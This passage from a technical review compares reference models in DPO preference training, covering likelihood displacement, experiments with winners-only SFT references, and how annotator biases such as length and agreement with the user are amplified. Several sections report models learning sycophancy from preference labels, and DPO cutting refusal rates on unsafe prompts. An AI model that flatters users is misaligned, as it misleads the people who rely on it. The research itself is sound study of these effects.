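| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model trained on both preferred and rejected responses was slightly worse, by about three points, than the one trained only on preferred responses. This gap is similar to the small gain that choosing between two responses can produce in theory. After DPO, the model trained on both was better. Its probabilities for other responses also fell more slowly, and its most likely tokens gained less probability. Both models produced some degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, but the model trained on both produced less.

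Ren and Sutherland chose this remedy to raise the probability of the losers before DPO lowers it. The same SFT should also recover the source policy, so in this case the better approximation to the source also gave better results.

This is the most direct evidence against leaving out the losers, but it has weaknesses. The size of the benefit differs between the two judges, and after two passes Claude's ratings showed almost none. SFT on both responses uses twice as many examples, so part of the gain could come from extra training. The SFT model was both the starting policy and the frozen reference, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those roles. Both models also went through the same amount of DPO, so a developer who stopped earlier with the winners-only model might have lost less.

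### The same fall with other references

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the winners' average log-probability "likelihood displacement". It calls the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

One experiment reproduced this drop in the preferred response's probability in about the simplest setting possible, running DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers after one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but this was harmless because variants such as "yes" replaced it. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of it went to "Yes".

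They explain this geometrically. A language model represents each token as a vector and gives it a high score when that vector points in a similar direction to the model's internal state. DPO moves the state toward the winner's vector and away from the loser's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part. What remains may have little to do with refusing or disagreeing, and can even point toward "Yes". This can happen with one prompt and one token, because the internal state changes too. In Ren's analysis of the output layer, the squeeze cancels in that case.

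Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in base models without any SFT, so the effect doesn't require a winners-only reference. They also developed a score for how similar the model's internal representations of two responses are, and trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in this score. The winners' probability fell most in the groups with the most similar pairs and rose in those with the least similar pairs.

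In another of their experiments, the reference was the same model that had generated the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated two answers to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model preferred refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. The losers came from the model being trained and were not especially unlikely, so making them more likely before DPO, as Ren and Sutherland recommend, might not have solved the problem.

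The results suggest that the winners-only reference is one of several reasons winners become less likely. It removes the room for winners to rise in probability, but so does any reference that fits the data well. It can also worsen the squeeze by leaving losers unlikely. The similarity of the responses in each pair, the number of passes over the data and the value of β can all matter as much or more.

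### What the fall does to quality

The refusal experiment shows that displacement can do serious damage. But Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so in ordinary use the displacement may often be benign. The winners' log-probability doesn't show which responses became more likely in their place, so it can't be used to tell harmful displacement from benign displacement.

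Yin and colleagues tested the winners-only recipe on computer code, where quality is easier to measure. They first confirmed that winners become less likely during DPO even after SFT on those winners. They then compared six models of up to seven billion parameters after SFT on winners alone and after SFT followed by DPO:

| Measure | Models that improved with DPO | Models that got worse | No change |
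|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in five attempts | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Secure code | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Working code without signs of poor design | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Working code that runs more efficiently than a baseline | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Working code that is simpler than a baseline | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Yin and colleagues argue that DPO helps when something better than the winner may exist. The winning program may not be the fastest possible, so moving away from it can lead to a faster one. A correct program can't become more correct, so moving away from it can't help. This is plausible, but the results are mixed. DPO improved simplicity in only half of the models, although the simplest program, like the fastest, is hard to identify. Many of the differences are small. On the 500 test problems, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 27.0% after SFT and 25.8% after DPO, a difference of six problems. A problem also usually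 has many correct programs, so the model may become less likely to write one of them without solving fewer problems.

### Methods that hold the winners up

Once a winner starts to become less likely, it tends to keep falling. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the winners that became less likely in the first pass of DPO kept falling in each of the next three passes. The figure was 4.21% with SquaredPO, a variant that strengthens the anchor on a winner as the winner becomes less likely.

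A more common fix is to add an SFT loss on the winners to the DPO loss. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusals more. Cho and colleagues note that with common settings, the added loss pushes up the winner's probability at least ten times as strongly as the DPO loss does. The added loss's share of this push grows during training, because DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy fits it. In effect, winners-only SFT continues throughout preference training, which may move the policy further from the source.

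Other methods penalize the policy when a winner becomes less likely than it was under the reference. Cho and colleagues propose a looser version that keeps each winner above a chosen fraction of its reference probability, provided that the loss falls at every step. Allowing some decrease matters when the reference is trained only on winners. If the reference fitted the winners perfectly, any other policy would lower their average log-probability, so a rule against lowering it would prevent DPO from changing the model.

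## Experiments that compare reference models

Developers mostly want to know which reference leads to a better model, not just how DPO changes the probabilities of winners and losers. Several research groups have compared references directly. The experiments from 2023 and 2024 mostly used models with 2.8 to 11 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current models. Later experiments were not much larger.

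Many of them use AlpacaEval 2. The scores below are the length-controlled ones, which correct for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

### The original DPO results

In their summarization experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained the same GPT-J model separately with DPO and with SFT on the preferred summaries, then used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with human-written summaries. This SFT did not significantly improve the model. DPO won about 61% of comparisons, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, won 57%.

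This is roughly what the theory predicts. The preferred summaries came from a model much like GPT-J, so SFT could learn little from them beyond which of two similar summaries the annotators had picked. Because the labels are noisy, that information adds only a few points of win rate.

In the dialogue experiment, DPO used a reference model fine-tuned only on preferred responses, and GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the test set. GPT-4 favored DPO's responses more than half the time, but it did not favor the reference model's responses that often. The only other method that did about as well was to sample 128 responses from the reference model and use a reward model to choose the best, which requires too much computation for ordinary use.

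DPO can therefore succeed with a winners-only reference, and it can improve a lot over SFT alone on the same winners. But Rafailov and colleagues tried only one reference for dialogue, so their result doesn't show whether another would have been better.

### A reference trained on safe responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, did change the reference. They started with a Llama-2-7B model after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Their preference data came from SafeRLHF, in which each response has a label of safe or unsafe and each pair has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They gave one copy of the model further SFT on the safe responses in SafeRLHF, then compared training with and without this extra step:

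| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| SFT on Alpaca, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on Alpaca and safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| SFT on Alpaca, then PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on Alpaca and safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Separate evaluation models produced these scores. The helpfulness score is relative to Beaver, the model released alongside the dataset.

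This result doesn't directly support the winners-only recipe, because a safe response isn't always the preferred one. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. SFT on safe responses therefore used both responses from pairs in which both were safe, only the winner from pairs in which one was safe, and neither from pairs in which both were unsafe.

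Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better match between the model and the preference data. The helpfulness scores support this, since they rose by 2.6 for DPO and 2.8 for PPO even though the filter selected responses for safety. Favoring safe responses would not obviously make a model more helpful, but learning to answer the kinds of questions in SafeRLHF could. The gain for PPO also suggests that the cause isn't specific to the DPO loss. PPO's reward model was trained on SafeRLHF responses, so it is probably more reliable for a policy that writes similar ones.

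Part of the safety gain probably came before DPO. Elsewhere, the paper lists a Llama-2-7B SFT model with a safety rate of 52.1%. This is probably the model with SFT on safe responses, in which case SFT added about 10 points and DPO added another 20. DPO added only 14 points when it started from the Alpaca model. A comparison with a model given the same amount of SFT on all the SafeRLHF responses, safe and unsafe, would have shown how much it mattered to keep only the safe ones.

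In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the choice of preference pairs mattered at least as much as the choice of reference. When they kept the safe-response reference but removed pairs with two unsafe responses, safety rose to 80.8% and helpfulness to 2.46. Also removing pairs with two safe responses raised safety to 95.8% but cut helpfulness to −2.86.

### How much the winners teach by themselves

If SFT on preferred responses already teaches a model most of what DPO would, then DPO should improve a reference model trained only on those responses by less. Pan, Cai and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this. They used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model whose only post-training was SFT, paired each prompt with five responses from several sources, and ranked the responses with a reward model.

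The first experiment varied the winners and losers separately on UltraFeedback prompts. When the loser was always the worst response, DPO scored 25.8 on AlpacaEval with a low-ranked response as the winner and 36.5 with the best response as the winner. When the winner was always the best response, scores ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5 as the loser changed. Another test kept the same winners and swapped the losers to widen the quality gap, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

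They also studied a version of DPO in which the winners are fixed but the losers are fresh samples from the current policy. In theory, this is almost the same as SFT on the winners. With a small β, every pair keeps a weight near one half, so each update adds the gradient of the winner's log-probability and subtracts that of the loser's. But the average gradient over the policy's own samples is zero:

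Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = 0,

since the probabilities always sum to one. The losers cancel out on average, leaving the SFT gradient and a weak pull toward the reference.

The AlpacaEval scores agree closely with this prediction:

| Training | Open Assistant 2 data | UltraFeedback data |
|---|---|---|
| Original SFT model | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| More SFT, on the best responses | 18.7 | 35.8 |
| DPO with the same winners and fresh losers | 19.0 | 37.6 |
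| Ordinary DPO, best response against worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |

SFT on the best responses achieved 73% of ordinary DPO's improvement on Open Assistant 2 and 97% on UltraFeedback. DPO's advantage was clearer on other benchmarks. With UltraFeedback, DPO scored 77.4 and SFT scored 74.1 on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, DPO scored 62.2 and SFT scored 57.1.

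This gain from SFT is too large to come from choosing between two of the model's own answers. The best responses were often much better than the model could write, so SFT mostly taught it to imitate better writers. Pan, Cai and colleagues did not run DPO again from the model with extra SFT, so their results don't show how much DPO would have added.

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) used both SFT and preference training to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions in keeping with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Experts curated about 2,800 answers for SFT, then about 5,400 preference pairs on many of the same prompts. In 91% of the pairs, experts had written the preferred answer. The researchers mixed these examples into a much larger training set and also trained every model with DPO on ordinary preference pairs.

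Expert assessors preferred the model trained on the curated SFT answers to the baseline in 51.3% of judgments, and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the curated preference pairs helped much less. Assessors preferred the model with them in 28.0% of judgments and the model without them in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

This resembles the winners-only recipe, since the SFT model had probably already seen many of the winners before DPO. It suggests that DPO on matching preference pairs can add little after SFT on good answers. However, no model was trained on the curated pairs without the curated SFT answers, so the pairs themselves might have been weak. The assessors also barely agreed when comparing the two curated models. Differences in answer length complicate the larger result, because the curated SFT model averaged 340 words per answer and the baseline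 averaged 152.

These experiments suggest that how much SFT on preferred responses helps depends mainly on who wrote them. It made almost no difference when a similar model had written the summaries, but helped a lot when the preferred responses came from experts or the best of several models.

### Stronger references

A winners-only reference should be somewhat better than the source policy, so it would be useful to know whether better references generally lead to better models. Liu, Liu and Cohan tested this by keeping the starting policy the same and changing only the frozen reference. They trained their two SFT models on UltraFeedback with two stronger models as references. The table shows the best AlpacaEval score across several values of β:

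| Model trained | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the strongest model, with a score of 34.40, but Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 was a better reference for Mistral-7B. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference for Tülu 2, however, DPO made Tülu 2 worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be similar to the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a pretrained model, while Tülu 2 comes from Llama 2. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only four combinations, and the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

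The best β also rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1 when the reference was both stronger and compatible. At β = 1, the optimal policy stays close to the reference, so DPO partly trains the model to copy the stronger one. Mistral-7B's best score was 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55.

In theory, the choice of reference model should matter less when β is smaller. At β = 0.1, using the stronger Mistral reference gave a score 5.6 points higher than using Mistral-7B's own SFT model, but at β = 0.01 the advantage was only 0.9 points. It rose again to 3.0 points at β = 0.005, where both runs scored worse.

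With the usual reference, Mistral-7B's score rose from 14.03 at β = 0.1 to 16.25 at 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at 0.005. But across the same three values, the policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in a growing share of held-out pairs (49.5%, 60.5% and 70.4%). A model can therefore get better at ranking existing responses while writing worse ones. Smaller values of β also sharply reduced the probability of the token that ends a response, which made the answers longer.

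Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, also found that a bigger reference isn't necessarily better. They ran DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models with three different references. For both, a 7-billion-parameter reference already trained with DPO worked better than a stronger 70-billion-parameter one. The average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.3 points higher for one model and 0.8 higher for the other.

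*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) compares ordinary DPO, using each of seven references in turn, with methods that combine several references. On SafeRLHF, ordinary DPO with six of the seven did better than every combined method. The paper concludes that the choice of a single reference matters little and that the reference is best seen as a check on grammatical coherence. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Mistral-7B's results at β = 1, but more consistent with those at β = 0.01.

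### References that already know the pairs

Kim and colleagues' main method, stepwise DPO, divides the preference data into parts and trains on them one after another. After each step, the current model becomes both the starting policy and the reference for the next. They applied it to a 10.7-billion-parameter SOLAR model, first with about 12,000 OpenOrca pairs and then with about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. At each stage, they measured the average reference margin on the UltraFeedback pairs:

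| Model | Had it trained on these pairs? | Average margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | No | −38.6 |
| After DPO on OpenOrca | No | −25.1 |
| After DPO on UltraFeedback as well | Yes | +84.4 |

The first increase, of 13.5 nats, must come from generalization, because the model had not yet trained on UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues think the second increase, of 109 nats, probably reflects overfitting.

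The model has probably learned which response won in particular pairs, because the 109-nat increase is too large to reflect response quality alone. The experiment followed an earlier recipe with β = 0.1, so the increase corresponds to an implicit reward difference of about 10.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the losing response should then win about one comparison in 57,000, and real judgments of response quality are not that reliable. Some of the increase could still be real learning, and testing on held-out UltraFeedback pairs would show how much.

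Kim and colleagues warn against using public models as references because their training data may overlap with the preference pairs. The training data for a winners-only reference overlaps with them by design. SFT would probably raise its margins less than preference training would, because SFT raises the log-probabilities of winners without directly lowering those of losers. The increase could still far exceed the 1 nat that ideal SFT on winners adds. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, repeated SFT raised the log-probability of training winners by 40 nats.

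Training the reference and the policy on the same preference pairs isn't always harmful. Pan, Shen and colleagues train a model with DPO, then use it as the reference when they train the original SFT model again. They split a preference dataset into two halves, trained a reference on each, and tried both references with each half. AlpacaEval scores were better when the reference had been trained on the same half as the policy.

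This may depend on how large the reference's margins are. Their method works by giving pairs different initial weights. If the reference had an average margin of +84 and the starting policy one of −39, as in Kim and colleagues' data, a typical pair would have an initial weight of almost exactly one at β = 0.1. With nearly every weight at its maximum, the method would no longer favor some pairs over others. A reference with moderate margins would preserve the differences in weight.

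### References that favor the loser

A reference can also rank the rejected response above the preferred one in many pairs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues) reports that Llama-3-8B did this less often after SFT and SimPO, but still did it in nearly half of the UltraFeedback pairs.

The paper's method, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on pairs with a negative reference margin by replacing that margin with zero. It leaves positive margins unchanged. If the reference margin is −40 and β = 0.01, this raises the initial weight on the pair from 0.5 to 0.6, and the policy must reach a higher margin to get the same loss.

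This change alone raised a Llama-3-8B model's AlpacaEval score from 24.3 with DPO to 28.8. Adding a small SFT loss on the winners to DPO raised the score only to 26.1. In a fuller version of HyPO, which also requires a larger margin between winner and loser, replacing the usual SFT reference with the SimPO model raised the score from 29.3 to 34.7. So a preference-trained reference can help, even though it still assigns many losers a higher probability than the winners.

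These results show that correcting the reference's rankings helps, but ideal SFT on winners changes the margins too little to correct the rankings. Memorization could fix them on the training pairs, but those corrections would not carry over to new questions.

### No reference, or a moving one

Some methods use no reference model. Liu and colleagues removed the reference from the DPO loss for Mistral-7B and left the rest unchanged. The best AlpacaEval score fell from 16.25 to 12.84, and the average answer grew from 359 to 745 tokens. ORPO, which has no reference but includes SFT on the preferred responses, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. It beat an earlier DPO model trained with β = 0.1 (13.42), but not DPO with a better β. The result of a comparison between methods can therefore depend on how carefully the researchers tuned DPO.

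The HyPO experiments compare AlpacaEval scores more broadly, including those of TR-DPO, SimPO and CPO. TR-DPO, developed by Gorbatovski and colleagues, updates the reference model during training. SimPO and CPO use no reference model, and CPO adds supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses.

| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 13.1 |
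| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 38.1 |

SimPO beat DPO and CPO lost to it in every row, so removing the reference is not enough to explain either result. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the length of the response, which could account for much of its advantage. TR-DPO is closer to DPO and improved on it in all four cases, by 1.4 to 7.5 points.

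Stepwise DPO is another way to move the reference, but its gain over ordinary DPO apparently came from the order of the data. With the dataset containing the easier pairs first, it raised SOLAR's average on the four benchmarks to 74.31, compared with 72.67 for DPO on all the data at once. When Kim and colleagues instead divided the data at random, the reference still moved between steps, but the average was 72.56, slightly below ordinary DPO.

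Xu and colleagues tested PPO with a running average of recent policies as the reference. On Anthropic's dialogue data, this barely raised the reward score, from 0.716 to 0.718. The gains were larger in programming, where the share of interview-level problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts rose from 14.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to the SFT model on difficult tasks.

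Another experiment ran DPO repeatedly, sampling new responses each time and using the latest model as the next reference. The safety rate reached 99.9% by the third round, but helpfulness stayed near −3. The responses, labels and reference all changed together, so this result is weak evidence about the reference's effect.

TR-DPO updates the reference policy during preference training, and its results suggest that changing the reference isn't harmful in general. Building the reference from preferred responses only also changes it, but just once, before preference training begins. The two methods also differ in what the new reference has learned from. TR-DPO copies a policy trained on both preferred and rejected responses, while the other method trains the reference to imitate preferred responses alone.

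### The missing comparison

In most of these studies, the starting policy and the reference are copies of the same model, so changing one changes the other. For example, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares DPO on a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT followed by DPO. Each run uses a frozen copy of its own starting policy as the reference, so a difference in results could come from a better starting policy, a different reference, or both. Liu and colleagues avoid this by holding the starting policy fixed, but their stronger references differ from the usual one in training data and sometimes in size.

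These comparisons are uncertain because a reference model given extra SFT has also had more training, and a reference that suits one β may not suit another. AI judges can also favor answers that resemble their own. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and did no human evaluation.

None of these studies isolates the effect of leaving out the rejected responses. Ren and Sutherland came closest when they compared SFT on preferred responses with SFT on both preferred and rejected responses, but SFT on both used twice as many examples.

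A fairer experiment would take relatively little compute. One reference would be trained on the winner from every pair, and the other on a response chosen from every pair by coin toss. Both training sets would have the same prompts and the same number of examples, but the second reference's training target would be the source policy. DPO could then be run with every combination of the two models as starting point and reference, giving four runs for each value of β. In theory, all four should produce nearly the same policy at β = 0.1. A large difference would mean that something outside the ideal theory, such as memorization or incomplete training, makes the choice of reference matter.

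## Whether annotator bias is counted twice

Annotators sometimes pick a response for reasons that have little to do with its quality. For example, they may favor answers that are long or that agree with them. SFT on the preferred responses teaches the model some of these preferences, and DPO then trains on the same comparisons, so a small bias in the labels might become a large one in the finished model.

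### Quality and bias through both stages

Split the annotators' reward into two parts,

r(y) = s(y) + b(y),

where s is the quality the developer wants and b is the annotators' bias. For small reward differences, ideal SFT on winners followed by DPO gives

π*(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp((1/β + 1/2)(s(y) + b(y))), approximately.

The winners-only recipe therefore does count bias twice, but it counts quality twice too, which has the same effect as a slightly smaller β.

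The balance between quality and bias doesn't change for large reward differences either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response's average win probability depends only on its total reward, so SFT on winners treats two responses with the same total alike, even if one total comes from quality and the other from bias. DPO does the same. If annotators will accept a slightly worse answer because it is longer, both stages trade quality for length at the same rate the annotators do.

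Suppose half of the source's responses have some irrelevant trait, quality is otherwise equal, and annotators pick the response with the trait 73% of the time. Ideal SFT on the preferred responses raises the trait's frequency from 50% to 62%. DPO with β = 1 then raises it to 81%, compared with 73% if the source is the reference. With β = 0.1, the trait appears in more than 99.99% of responses with either reference. Most of this amplification comes from the small β and would occur even if training counted the bias only once.

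Even if the balance between quality and a biased trait such as length stays the same in the reward, it can get worse in the output. As the total tilt grows, quality may stop improving while the biased trait keeps growing, because a correct answer can't become more correct but can nearly always become longer.

### What the comparisons cannot correct

The calculation covers only traits that differ within pairs. If both responses in a pair are unsafe, the label carries no information about safety. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) note that adding the same amount to the reward of both responses leaves the DPO loss unchanged. SFT, by contrast, also learns traits that the two responses share, because it raises the probability of everything in the winner.

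Suppose the source answers a certain kind of request unsafely 90% of the time, and annotators always prefer a safe answer when they see one. In 81% of pairs both answers are unsafe, so 81% of the winners are unsafe. Fine-tuning on these winners would make a model that already declined such requests much less safe. DPO could then provide training signal about safety only from the 18% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

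This problem comes from imitating a source whose responses have flaws, not from leaving out the rejected responses. SFT on both responses would be worse because it would copy the source's full 90% rate, whereas SFT on only the preferred responses lowers that rate, though only slightly.

Such pairs occur in practice. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), a study of the small model OPT-350M, reports that pairs whose winner and loser are equally harmful are easy to find in Anthropic's dialogue data. It attributes some of its DPO model's harmful responses to these pairs but doesn't count them. In the SafeRLHF experiment by Xu and colleagues, removing pairs with two unsafe responses improved both safety and helpfulness.

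The policy can also learn the writing style of the preferred responses even if no annotator selected for that style. If one model wrote both responses in each pair, they share its style, so SFT copies it and DPO has little effect on it. If a large model wrote the preferred responses and a small one wrote the rejected ones, the style differs within every pair, and both SFT and DPO push the policy toward the large model's style.

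For example, suppose a stock phrase appears in 20% of the large model's responses and 2% of the small model's, and the responses don't differ in any other way. With β = 1, the optimum that Pan, Cai and colleagues derived for independent winners and losers puts the phrase's frequency after DPO at 20% with the small model as the reference, 60% with a reference trained on both responses, and 75% with a winners-only reference. This is literally double counting, although the bias comes from how the dataset was built, not from an annotator. At β = 0.1, the phrase would appear in nearly every response with any of the three references.

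Label errors also enter both stages, and the second stage doesn't check the first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that most real annotation has an error rate of 5% to 20%. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which would imply an error rate of about 25% if both groups made random errors equally often and had no real differences in taste.

With unlimited data, random errors are fairly harmless. If annotators flip a fraction ε of the labels, the tilt from SFT on winners shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so a 20% error rate leaves 60% of it. This weakens quality and bias equally. For DPO, *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a correction that cancels the average effect of the errors:

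L_robust = ((1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w)) / (1 − 2ε),

where L(y_w, y_l) is the ordinary DPO loss and L(y_l, y_w) is the loss with the labels swapped. The same trick works for SFT, but it requires subtracting a fraction of the loser's log-probability, and the winners-only recipe has thrown the loser away. A developer who corrects only the DPO loss still has the uncorrected errors in the reference.

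### Length

Length is the easiest bias to measure. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues found that preferred responses were on average 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and 8% longer in a dataset of Reddit summaries. They cite *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal and colleagues, for the link between this preference and the long answers that models trained with RLHF give.

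These averages give a rough estimate of the first count. Winners and losers together represent the source, so a model that matched the winners exactly would write answers 2.5% longer than the source's for the dialogues and 3.7% longer for the summaries. Park and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, using the original DPO code, and got answers about twice as long as those in the preference data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers. If SFT came close to matching the winners, nearly all of the increase in length happened during DPO.

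The preference for length is stronger in a more recent dataset, MultiPref. Ferrara and colleagues found that when one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, it won 73% of the time. Such pairs made up 59% of the judgments, so these much longer responses account for about 43% of winners, compared with 29% if annotators had ignored length. They trained a reference on the response that most annotators chose in each comparison, then ran DPO with β = 0.1. Average length rose from 289 to 385 tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 310 to 378 for an 8-billion-parameter one. They measured both starting lengths after SFT on the winners, so the experiment measures only the second count.

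Annotators may not be responsible for all of this growth. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is itself sensitive to length, and reports that a modified loss shortens answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance. A comparison within MultiPref also suggests a cause besides the annotators. They favored Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, but DPO raised the smaller model's use of Markdown only from 58% to 62%, a change within the noise. Fewer pairs differed in formatting than in length, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, DPO in practice evidently doesn't amplify every bias by the same factor, as it would in the ideal calculation.

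As a remedy, Park and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to length from the reward. This kept answers much closer to the SFT model's length, with no statistically significant loss in win rate. But the penalty has to be tuned. When Ferrara and colleagues used the published strength on MultiPref, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the Markdown rate rose to 70%, apparently because the optimization pressure had shifted from length to Markdown.

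### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that annotators were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People and preference models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one.

Agreement is harder to classify than length because a response should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table gives their results for three sets of human preferences. Each gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

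| Dataset | Winner agreed more | Winner agreed less | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

In Anthropic's data, which the original winners-only experiment used, the winner is the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs, compared with 30.2% if a coin toss picked the winner. SFT on the winners therefore starts with a small excess of agreement. Much of it seems to belong to s rather than b, because the gap is far larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its voters favored agreement most strongly in one of the categories where the user was wrong.

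Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified agreement could teach a model a general link between agreeing and reward. If so, a model might learn to flatter from labels that contain almost no flattery, and it could learn this during both SFT and DPO. But their figures, like Sharma and colleagues' figures for human preferences, describe the labels. These figures make double counting of sycophancy plausible but don't measure it.

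### Planting a bias and training on it

A planted bias is easier to trace than a natural one. Ferrara and colleagues signed UltraFeedback responses with first names that American readers associate with women or men and with Black or white people. They then simulated 60 annotators who favored some names, and trained on the resulting labels.

Before SFT, the researchers replaced the signatures on the preferred responses with random ones. The resulting reference policy was balanced by both gender and race, with about half of the probability on women's names and about half on Black-coded names. DPO raised these shares to 96% and 99%, respectively, in the smaller model and to 97% and 99% in the larger one. The simulated annotators had disagreed much more about race than about gender, but disagreement only partly canceled the bias in their votes, and DPO amplified the remaining bias.

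The experiment shows how strongly DPO amplifies a bias counted once. It can't show what a second count adds, because random signatures were used to remove the bias from SFT, but a rough estimate is possible. When two responses differed only in the gender of the name, the woman's name won about 72% of the time. If the pairs had been independent samples from a balanced source, ideal SFT on the winners would have raised the share of women's names from 50% to 61%. If DPO had then added the same log-odds as it did in the smaller model, the final share would have been about 98% instead of 96%. Rerunning the experiment with the winners' original signatures would test this directly.

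Their correction, BA-DPO, adds a term to the DPO loss to account for the annotators' preference for a trait the developer specifies in advance. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift in names and about half of the added length on MultiPref. By default it returns the trait to its frequency in the reference, so if the reference is built only from preferred responses, it removes the second counting of the bias but keeps the first. The developer can set a target frequency instead, which makes sense for names but not for length, where no one knows the right value.

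Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the labels alone can't distinguish real quality from a bias that all annotators share. A second training stage on the same comparisons can't do it either, so someone has to decide which traits count as bias.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* comes closer to measuring both counts. It trained Llama-3.1-8B toward and away from repetition and sycophancy, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO in the same direction. The paper gives two behavioral scores for each run, and for sycophancy both were always higher after training toward it than after training away from it:

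| Training toward sycophancy | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.886 | 0.646 |
| DPO | 0.370 | 0.474 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.851 | 0.666 |

The second stage added almost nothing here. For repetition, the first score also stayed the same, at 0.97, but the second score rose from 0.72 after SFT to 0.94 after SFT and DPO. So two stages can push a trait further than one, but they don't always.

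SFT also had more effect than DPO in these runs, whereas in the ideal case a small β would give DPO the larger effect. The examples were made to show the behavior, so SFT could teach it by imitation. In ordinary preference data, both winners and losers have most of the annotators' favorite traits to some degree. SFT changed the internal features that the researchers associated with each behavior far more than DPO did, and DPO after SFT did not restore them. This suggests that DPO may not undo a habit that the reference picked up from the winners. But the experiment trained in a chosen behavior rather than following an incidental bias through human labels, and it had no reference trained on both winners and losers for comparison.

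### Selection over many rounds

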